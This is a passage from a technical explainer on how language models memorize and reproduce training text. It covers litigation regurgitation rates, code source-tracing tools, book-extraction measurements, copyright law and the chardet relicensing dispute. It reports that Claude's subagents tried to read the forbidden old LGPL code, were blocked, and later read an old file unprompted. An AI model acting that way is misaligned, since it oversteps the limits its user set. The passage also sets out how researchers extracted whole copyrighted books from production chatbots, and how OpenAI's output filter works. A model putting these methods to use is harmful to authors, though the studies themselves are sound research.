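| Book authors | Regurgitation of their books | 108 million (ChatGPT) | 31 | 0.00003% |
| Microsoft, for news articles | At least 16 shared words | 8.2 million (Copilot) | 59,545 | 0.73% |

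Microsoft's rate is about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate for news articles. Much of the difference probably comes from how each company defined a match. OpenAI's brief does not state how many words had to match where it reports the 24 instances, and it refers to a separate statement of facts. Microsoft also reported only 24 responses that met a stricter standard than 16 shared words, so the same logs can produce very different rates depending on the definition.

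Some of the difference may also come from web search. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that a chatbot can output an article word for word without having memorized it, because it has just retrieved the page. Copilot and later versions of ChatGPT search the web. To attribute a match to training, an analyst would have to identify and remove conversations that used retrieval, or at least check whether the retrieved pages contained the matching text.

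The 20 million conversations contain 95 million separate outputs, so dividing the 14 book matches by outputs instead of conversations gives a rate almost five times lower. Because most conversations have nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works, neither rate estimates how often ChatGPT regurgitates an article when a user asks about it.

OpenAI also filters what users receive, so its rates reflect that filtering. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it checks outputs against training sequences that its internal tests found the models likely to regurgitate. The check uses a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, a program uses several hashes of it to pick positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check an output, the program hashes each sequence in it the same way. If any of the bits is 0, the sequence is definitely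 not in the filter, and if all are 1, it probably is. The filter is fast and compact because it never stores the text itself. A low rate in the logs is therefore evidence about ChatGPT as a product, but much weaker evidence about what its models have memorized. Tests that target a chosen work are better suited to measuring memorization.

The publishers dispute the sample. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued. They also object that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that these changes left too few conversations that used web retrieval. If they are right, the sample understates how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles,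 but many of the missing cases would involve retrieval rather than memorization. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and that request was still pending in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in an October brief, and the court had not yet ruled on the publishers' motion for summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

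The publishers did state a rule for the reverse search, which looked for their articles in the defendants' data. According to PPC Land, the *Times* and the Daily News group seek judgment only for articles where the defendants' copy contains at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. This combines Broder's containment measure with a minimum run length. The publishers remove quoted material before comparing, so two articles don't match merely because they quote the same speech, though reprinted agency reports could still match.

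### Finding the source of generated code

Exact lookup works poorly on code when the model has changed the names. Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker to handle such cases. It needs access to the training data and works in three steps:

1. A neural network called SourceTracker converts a fragment of code into an embedding.
2. A vector database returns the 100 stored snippets with the closest embeddings.
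3. Winnowing compares fingerprints to re-rank those 100.

The database links each embedding to some of its neighbors. A search follows these links toward embeddings closer to the query, so it examines only a small part of the collection. Winnowing alone took time roughly proportional to the size of the collection, which would be too slow for billions of files. In the hybrid, winnowing always processes 100 snippets.

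Gurioli and colleagues took ten million snippets from The Stack v2, the public code collection used to train StarCoder2, and set some aside for testing. They cut fragments of different lengths from the test snippets, replaced some of the names in half of the fragments, and searched for each fragment's original among 100,000 snippets. Each search scores 1 if it ranks the true source first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. The table gives the average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, as a percentage.

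| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | SourceTracker alone | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

The hybrid does badly on very short fragments because SourceTracker often leaves the true source out of its 100 candidates, and winnowing cannot recover it. From 60 tokens, or about six and a half lines of code, the hybrid beats both of its parts. OLMoTrace does best at seven tokens because such a short fragment rarely includes a changed name. In longer fragments, each changed name breaks the match, and the short runs that remain occur in many files. The comparison may be unfair to OLMoTrace, because Gurioli and colleagues describe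 its test as using renamed code but compare it with scores from the test that renamed only half of the fragments.

The renaming was mild. Only words longer than three letters that occurred more than twice in a fragment could be renamed, and each had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string. When Gurioli and colleagues raised that chance to 60%, the hybrid's average score across all lengths fell only from 71.8 to 68.6. But a model adapting code to a new project may rename nearly everything, including words that occur once.

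A larger limitation is that the fragments came straight from the stored snippets, so every search had a right answer. The test did not measure what HybridSourceTracker returns for code that a model wrote without drawing on any one source. Because the tool always returns a ranked list, a user would need a threshold for deciding when the top result is a likely source. The failed searches give some idea of what results look like when none is the true source. Gurioli and colleagues asked a language model to rate wrongly retrieved snippets from 1 (independent of the fragment) to 5 (clearly derived from it). The average rose from 1.4 for seven-token fragments to 2.6 for 480-token ones, while the true sources averaged 3.5 to 4.9. The ratings usually distinguished wrong results from right ones, but the wrong results looked more plausible for longer fragments.

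Gurioli and colleagues limited HybridSourceTracker to Type 1 and Type 2 clones because a unique source cannot be defined once a model adds or changes statements, or writes the same behavior differently. The resulting code may be a transformation of one source or a generalization from many. For example, the functions that OLMo reproduced only in behavior had many relatives in the training data. Exact copies raise the same problem. If twenty repositories contained the same function, the test would count only the snippet that the fragment was cut from as correct.

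### Lookups in coding assistants

Developers who use a commercial coding assistant usually can't search its training data, so the available tools search public code instead. GitHub has documented a Copilot setting that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. Users can have Copilot hide suggestions that match or nearly match, or allow them and see a list of the matching repositories and their licenses. Including the surrounding code reduces false alarms for short, common code. For example, a one-line isEven function would match thousands of files on its own, but is less likely to match when the lines before it are included. A match shows that the code is public but doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

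Some chatbots provide links with the code they write. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, asked Bing CoPilot and Gemini to solve common programming tasks and examined 1,520 links. They judged 66% of Bing CoPilot's links and 28% of Gemini's to be relevant. They first excluded trivial snippets, which were likely to appear on the web by chance because there was essentially only one way to write them. Two people independently judged whether each snippet was trivial and disagreed on about one in five, so deciding which matches could be coincidence is partly subjective even for experienced programmers.

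*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico et al., 2025) is an extension for Copilot that checks such links automatically. It asks a language model to search the web for pages related to a piece of generated code, extracts the code from those pages, and keeps a link only if that code is similar enough to the generated code. Users can set a threshold for either the cloning ratio, which is the share of the generated code's lines that a clone detector matches, or a measure that compares how often each token occurs.

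Only 29 of the 278 links that the web search returned for 101 tasks from one collection led to code that the researchers considered highly relevant, as did only 14 of 263 links for 100 tasks from another. Filtering the links by cloning ratio helped a lot. In the first collection, 88% of the links with a ratio of at least 0.5 were correct, as were all of those with a ratio of at least 0.8. Filtering by token similarity worked less well, with 58% and 81% correct at the same thresholds. These percentages are based on a few dozen correct links, and nobody could measure how many true sources the tool missed, because no benchmark records where generated code came from.

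CodeGenLink also can't tell which of two matching pieces of code came first. If a developer publishes code that a language model wrote, a later search could list that page as the likely origin of the same model's output. Comparing the page's date with the model's training cutoff would catch some of these cases, because a page published after the cutoff can't be the source, but an earlier date doesn't show that the page is the source.

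## Prompting a model to reproduce a known work

To test whether a model can reproduce a particular book, researchers give it a passage from the book and measure how much of its continuation matches the text that follows. The usual test, as in the Wikipedia experiment, prompts the model with 50 tokens and counts a success if it writes the next 50 exactly. The model normally uses greedy decoding, which means it always outputs its most probable next token. Searching chat logs, by contrast, can show that a model reproduced a book only if a user's request happened to bring the book up.

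This test gives only a yes or a no, and the no can be wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 1 models. The greedy continuation from the 13-billion-parameter version differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the test gives a no. But chatbots usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and sampled that way, this model would write Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

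### The probability of extraction

Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters, and can read off the probability it gives to every possible next token. The probability that the model will write a given 50-token continuation is therefore

p = p1 × p2 × … × p50

where p1 is the probability of the continuation's first token after the prompt, p2 is the probability of its second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on. Researchers get all 50 numbers by running the true text through the model once, so they don't need to generate anything.

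If the probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.98, p is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the model would write the passage word for word in about 36% of attempts. The table shows how quickly p falls as the mean falls. The last column gives the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one exact copy.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the whole 50-token passage | Attempts needed |
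|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 3,200 |
| 0.50 | about one in a quadrillion | about 3 quadrillion |

A model can correctly predict about half of the tokens in a passage because it knows English well, but a model that averages 0.98 over 50 tokens of a novel has almost certainly learned that passage.

### Results by book and by model

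*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated this probability throughout 200 books for 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that was in the training data of several of the models. The researchers drew half at random and hand-picked the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the 200 are not a representative sample.

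One study moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each window were the prompt and the last 50 were the target. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one target whose probability, given its prompt, reaches a chosen threshold. The lowest threshold was 0.1%.

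The table gives coverage at three higher thresholds for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
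| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Like *Sandman Slim*, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even at the 0.1% threshold. Models of similar size differed a lot on the same book. At that threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size.

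An average over many books hides these differences. When Cooper and colleagues tested passages drawn at random from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of them. If all the books were the same length, a model could reach that figure by memorizing 0.6% of every book, or by memorizing all of 1,200 books and none of the other 198,800. Llama is closer to the second case, since it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average is therefore weak evidence about any one author's book, though AI companies have cited low averages as evidence that memorization is a rare bug.

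Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Low coverage with short prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book.

High coverage also does not mean that a user could extract the book. Every window starts with 50 tokens of the true text, so anyone copying a novel this way would already need half of it. In a more realistic test on *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of one, and supplied a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is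 a perfect match. Many of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

### Counting copies with small changes

A single substituted token can make the probability of an exact copy very low. In these studies, the models could choose only among their 40 most probable tokens at each step, so if the book's token ranks 41st, the probability of an exact copy is zero even if the model gets every other token right. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text has a probability of 0.143, and two slightly altered versions have probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067. The probability of an exact or nearly exact copy is therefore at least 0.358.

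Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable variant is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search to find the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those within a set number of edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability. It takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random sampling can take 100,000 samples. On Wikipedia passages, the share that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1% rose from 1.42% for exact copies to 2.57% when small edits were allowed.

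### Near-verbatim recall

Researchers who test a commercial chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities, so they have to compare the text it produces with the book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, designed a score for this called near-verbatim recall. It is stricter than adding up common substrings of six words or more, because it counts only long blocks that appear in the same order as in the book:

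1. Find the longest run of words that the output and the book share, then repeat the search on the text before it and the text after it.
2. Join neighboring runs separated by no more than two words, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words in the remaining blocks by the length of the book.

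Suppose an output shares runs of 60, 25 and 40 words with a novel, with one changed word after the first run and six after the second. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 85 words, and step 3 adds the third, for a total of 125 words, all of which count. If the last run had only 14 words, step 2 would discard it, the remaining 85 words would fall short of 100, and none of the passage would count. The score therefore misses some real copying, including passages that appear out of order, but it produces very few false positives. Output that retells the plot in new words, with the same characters, scores zero.

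In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the first *Harry Potter* book on a plain request, with near-verbatim recall of 76.8% and 70.3% respectively. Their longest single blocks were 9,070 and 6,337 words. After the opening, the models had only their own output to continue from.

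Results for other books were usually much lower. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, which is still about 3,700 words because the novel is so long. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers chose Gemini's settings because they produced the most text from *Harry Potter*, so 76.8% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result. The settings also differed between models, so the two scores do not show which model had memorized more.

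### Why length matters

Carlini (2025) argues that if a model outputs a long and unique piece of its training data, the only possible explanation is that the model has stored it. The usual minimum length is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A 9,070-word block of *Harry Potter* is far too long to attribute to chance.

Short matches are weaker evidence of copying, especially when researchers generate a lot of text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That study's main score counts a word of the book as reproduced if it belongs to a run of at least five words that appears in any output. The study generated 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, so a book with 300 excerpts would be compared with 30,000 outputs,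 about 100 times as much text as the book itself. If a phrase like Cooper's made-up example, "two cups on the table", occurred six times in the book, a single output containing it would count as reproducing all six occurrences.

With 12 million words of output (M), a novel of 120,000 words (N) and a one-in-four chance of agreeing on each word (p), the rough formula M × N × p^n gives over a billion expected chance matches for runs of five words (n = 5), and more than one for every run length up to 20 words. One in four is a high estimate, but the study had no control to show how much of the 85–90% came from chance. Cooper accepts that the study also found genuine copying, including runs of several hundred words. Cooper has a stake in the dispute, having helped create the rival measures, but anyone could settle this point by computing the same score for a book that the models had never seen.

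### Ruling out other sources

Even a long match may come from the prompt rather than the model's parameters. The prompts in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* included a summary about half as long as the excerpt, with the events in the same order, and the summaries often contained exact phrases from the book. The study removed overlaps of five words or more with the prompt, but a detailed summary can steer a model toward the original wording without containing it. Prompts should therefore include as little of the work as possible.

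Testers also need to turn off web search or check which pages the chatbot retrieved.

Quotations are harder to deal with because the model has memorized them, but not necessarily from the book under test. Cooper and colleagues ran their book test on Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce text in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A tester who did not know where those lines came from might have concluded that Phi 4 was trained on Coates's book. Copyright notices cause the same problem. Testers can avoid this error by searching for each matching passage elsewhere and excluding those with an older or widely copied source.

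Running the same procedure on books published after the model's training data ended tests for all of these problems together. Such negative controls matter for the sliding window because each character falls inside about 20 targets and coverage uses the most probable one, which makes it more likely that a character is counted as covered by chance. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was zero apart from the copyright notice. With longer prompts, only one of about 62,000 targets had a probability as high as 10^-16, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% threshold.

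Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on July 31, 2025, as their control, and none of the models continued its opening correctly. This is reassuring, but the procedure stopped after that first step, so they did not measure the near-verbatim recall score for a long continuation of an unknown book. The 100-word minimum makes a high score very unlikely, but they could have checked by continuing the control book anyway.

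In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama's training data with close controls, which were later books by the same authors. They removed old quotations from the controls and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21, far below 0.1%. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but essentially none of *Killer Instinct*, where only one window exceeded the threshold. A threshold based on one later book per author may be too low, because another book might contain a more predictable sentence. But raising the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* 100,000-fold, to 10^-16, still left 55.6% of the book above it, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Some works have no close match. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories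 by Arthur Conan Doyle, who is dead. Testers then have to use other new fiction and say that the comparison is looser.

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story, but the narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt. The names must have come from training data, either the novel or something written about it, so the output was partly derived from that data even though the model did not reproduce the book.

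### How easily a work must come out

Whether a model has memorized a book is a separate question from whether the model is a copy of that book under copyright law. Courts have disagreed on the second question. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced when prompted. That ruling is under appeal. An English court ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. US courts have not yet decided the question.

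In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) ask how likely reproduction has to be before a model contains a copy under US law. The Copyright Act requires a work to be fixed in an object in a form "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed music file meets this test although its bits look nothing like the song. Microsoft Word has every letter needed to write *Hamlet* but does not contain the play, because the user would have to supply all of it.

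Llama 3.1 70B is close to being a compressed file of *Harry Potter*, since a prompt of a few words produces the book every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model. For *Sandman Slim*, they see no copy in any meaningful legal sense. The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 is a copy, the other 999 were not stored in the model, and it seems odd to say that the copy was. On this view, the model contains ingredients, and the user's prompt produces the work from them.

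Lemley and Cooper also give the main argument against this view. Each of the other 999 outputs may have had a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorized text 100,000 times more likely than any of them. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, might then return it on the first attempt. A low probability under random sampling therefore does not always mean a work is hard to extract.

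They tentatively conclude that courts will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared. Their standard would exclude much of what models memorize. Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it could be expected to reproduce passages covering only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if small edits were allowed. A passage that barely counted as memorized would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second.

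Haviv and colleagues, who want to distinguish memorization from copying in the legal sense, doubt that extraction shows what a model contains. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program turns the signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model under test writes the text itself, without a separate program, and that controls can rule out the prompt as the source. Their reply is sound on the technical point, but it does not settle whether the law should treat a passage that nobody could practically extract as a copy.

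If the test is ease of extraction, whether a model contains a copy of a work also depends on the available extraction methods. Researchers found many more reproducible passages in the same models when they used token probabilities instead of greedy decoding, and more again when they allowed small edits. A model released in 2024 could therefore start to count as containing a copy of a novel in 2026 because someone published a better search algorithm.

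## Two disputes argued from similarity: the chardet rewrite and the Suno ruling

Similarity served as evidence for opposite conclusions in two 2026 disputes. In March, the maintainer of the Python library chardet cited a similarity score of almost zero as proof that an AI-assisted rewrite was independent of the original code. In July, a Munich court inferred that Suno's music model had memorized six songs because its output closely resembled them.

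### Access, similarity and filtering

In the United States, a plaintiff without direct evidence of copying can prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The similarity has to be in elements that copyright protects, and independent creation is a complete defense.

For software, many US courts isolate the protected elements with a procedure from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an appeals court decision of 1992:

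1. Describe the original program at several levels, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose.
2. At each level, set aside whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard programming idioms and anything that efficiency or outside constraints dictate.
3. Compare what is left with the other program.

Two programs that swap faces in videos will both look for a face before replacing it, and both will probably import OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. Step 2 removes these similarities because almost anyone writing such a program would produce them. Deleting template code before running JPlag on contest solutions serves the same purpose.

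The court found that Altai's rewritten program did not infringe. Altai had produced it by clean-room engineering, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes new code from the specification without seeing the original. This separation is evidence against access. With generative models, access is often easy to prove because the original is public and probably in the training data, so the argument depends on similarity.

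### A new license for chardet

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a piece of text. Mark Pilgrim released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" license, which requires modified versions to carry the same license. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, complained in 2021 that the license kept chardet out of Python's standard library and that he could not change it. In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Anthropic's Claude, under the permissive MIT license.

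Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the licensed code, so calling the result a complete rewrite was irrelevant. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code and that a comparison tool had shown the new code to be independent.

The tool was JPlag. Besides its usual score (the average in the table below), it reports a maximum, which compares the matched tokens with the size of the smaller program alone. These are some of the figures that Blanchard later published:

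| Releases compared | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Release 6.0.0 kept its predecessor's detection code, and Blanchard himself calls the release a derivative. Its average similarity score was only 3.3% because he had added a lot of new material, but its maximum score was 80% because of the old code.

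The average for 7.0.0 would have been only about 3% even if Claude had copied every token from 6.0.0, because 6.0.0 is much larger. The 47 matching tokens JPlag found and the two scores imply that 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens and 6.0.0 more than 200,000. The maximum of 1.3% is therefore the informative figure.

The 47 tokens are not evidence of copying either. They come from three matches: import statements for unrelated modules, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag matched with a series of variable assignments.

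Blanchard also reports that Git, which records changes to the code, attributes 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 to Pilgrim and none of the 3,931 lines in 7.0.0. This adds little evidence, since Git would attribute any old line that Claude had reworded to Blanchard.

### What Claude had seen

Blanchard published transcripts of the sessions, which are better evidence than the scores. He told Claude to start in an empty repository and to use no LGPL code. On the first day, Claude's subagents (helper processes it starts for smaller jobs) tried to look through his copy of the old library, and he blocked them. He then directed Claude to three old files for facts such as which languages use which encodings. He had written nearly all of the code in those files.

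Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, subagents read another old file, universaldetector.py, in full without being told to. Blanchard had asked Claude to make the new version accept the old version's settings. The file has 567 lines, 510 of them his, and includes design patterns from Mozilla's original code. Claude and its subagents never read the files containing the old detection methods during the sessions.

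At least one overlap probably comes from the old code. Copydetect, a tool based on winnowing, found a 10% match between universaldetector.py and its counterpart in 7.0.0. Part of the match is a table of equivalent encodings, which Blanchard argues any such library would need. But his log also lists a table of encoding names among the things the subagents took from the old file. Copyright may well not protect such a table, so Claude could have copied it without infringing.

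Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked for a description from memory, Claude explained how the library's state machines check whether bytes are valid in each encoding. It got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components and invented names for states that have only numbers in the source. Blanchard concludes that Claude's memory was not a reliable copy of the code. Such knowledge could still shape a new program even if none of the program's tokens matched the original.

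### Objections and replies

A low similarity score doesn't rule out derivation. Corbet gives the hypothetical example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be low, but most people would agree that the translation was derived from the original. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer, made the related point that the question is whether the architecture is the same, and Blanchard accepts this.

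Blanchard responds that Claude replaced the architecture. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running confidence score. Version 7.0.0 sends the text through 12 stages in sequence, and each stage either identifies the encoding or narrows the list of candidates. Blanchard also compared the new version with three detectors from other organizations. All of them look first for a marker at the start of the file, discard encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, and rank the rest statistically.

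This comparison is a way to find out what the task dictates, as Altai's second step requires. One of the three, IBM's, is a weaker comparison because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet, so its resemblance to chardet could come from that paper.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable expression that survived from earlier versions or offered another workable theory of a license violation.

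Fontana argues from what remains in the new code, and Pilgrim from how the maintainers produced it. If nothing protected survived, a copyright claim would probably fail even if Claude had drawn on the old library throughout. But Blanchard went further and called 7.0.0 "an independent work", and low similarity is much weaker evidence of independence.

### Rewrites made with the original at hand

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, measured how much weaker a low similarity score is as evidence of independence when the rewriter has the original source code. They had coding agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with it in their workspace, so none of the 69 rewrites was independent.

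An operator pasted fixed prompts, told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early, and never edited the code. The agent then repaired its rewrite until it passed five or six tests comparing its results with the original's. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original's lines, so a rewrite could pass without reproducing everything the original did.

For the first 15 rewrites, five agents worked on one project, a face-swapping tool, under three prompts. The median JPlag score was 64% when they had to keep the file layout and rewrite line by line, 51% when they also had to change the programming style, and 22% when they had to redesign the program from the ground up. All 15 rewrites passed the tests after repairs, and the initial rewriting took a median of 18 minutes.

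The other 54 rewrites all used the ground-up prompt. Three agents each rewrote each project three times.

| Project | Median score | Lowest | Highest | Below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 9.1% | 1.8% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 |
| algo (private network setup) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 |
| agenticSeek (browsing and coding agent) | 14.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 16.5% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 |
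| PDFMathTranslate (document translation) | 11.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 |
| heretic (removing refusals from language models) | 26.0% | 5.5% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 |

By JPlag's average score, 42 of the 54 were below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the tests. By its maximum score, 35 were below 25%. The researchers chose the 25% threshold themselves, since nobody has established one for whole projects.

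The same agent with the same prompt and project could produce very different scores. Three runs of Claude on algo scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance, compared with 14% for the choice of project and 0.1% for the choice of agent. The rest came from particular agents doing better or worse on particular projects. In 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, the three runs fell on both sides of 25%.

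Some of the variation came from agents that left old files in place, as in the 80.4% case. When Moumoula and colleagues excluded heretic, the project where this happened, differences between identical runs still accounted for 52% of the variation.

A maintainer could therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring result. In all 18 combinations, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less.

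### How much a score of 1.3% proves

JPlag also finds some similarity between unrelated programs. Across 1,215 pairs of rewrites of different projects, the median score was 3.0% and the highest was 10.5%. Of the 54 ground-up rewrites, 22 (41%) scored 10.5% or lower against their own originals. If independent programs always score in this range, such a score is only about 2.5 times as likely for an independent program as for a ground-up rewrite. The ratio would be smaller if independent programs for the same task sometimes score above 10.5%.

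Moumoula and colleagues correctly conclude that chardet's score is compatible with both an independent program and a rewrite made from the source. But 1.3% is somewhat better evidence than an average score in that range would be, because none of their finished rewrites scored below 1.8%. Even if as many as 5% of ground-up rewrites scored lower, a sample of 54 could still miss them. Their projects also differ from chardet, since five of the six mostly call machine-learning libraries, while chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

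Claude also had less access to the source code than the agents in the experiment, which could read the original in their workspace. It had only parts of chardet in its sessions and otherwise relied on training. The agents' models had probably seen the six projects in training too, but because every agent had the original, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading the code from the effect of remembering it. A model working from memory would probably produce fewer matching tokens than one with the source open, so low scores would be more common among derived programs and weaker evidence of independence.

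### Telltale facts that anyone would include

Moumoula and colleagues looked for more durable traces of the originals by extracting between 97 and 172 facts from each, including the outside libraries it imports, the functions it calls and its distinctive strings and numbers. The ground-up rewrites retained 48% of these facts on average, compared with 13% for unrelated projects. In this comparison, the facts seem to identify the source.

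The result changed when they compared the rewrites with new programs for the same task. One of the researchers wrote a control for each project from a description of what the project should do. On a larger set of facts, the controls shared 50% with the originals and the rewrites shared 44%. For imports, the figure was 54% for both. Only 19 of the 54 rewrites shared more facts with the original than the control did. Scores based on these facts and on imports had AUCs of 0.40 and 0.45, so neither distinguished rewrites from controls better than guessing.

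The controls are the weakest part of the study. There is only one for each project, so the AUC figures are very uncertain. Their author had read the originals and may have carried facts over from them, which would make rewrites and controls harder to tell apart. The author also added code to the controls after seeing the first results, which for the face-swapping tool turned the rewrites' average lead of 8.3 points into a deficit of 2.5. The experiment still shows that comparing a suspect program only with unrelated ones exaggerates the evidence of copying, but with these controls it doesn't prove that no trace of the source survives a rewrite.

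The researchers recommend relying on records of how someone produced the code, such as prompts, logs and workspace contents. In the chardet case, the transcripts showed that Claude's subagents had read universaldetector.py, which nobody could have learned from the score of 1.3%.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

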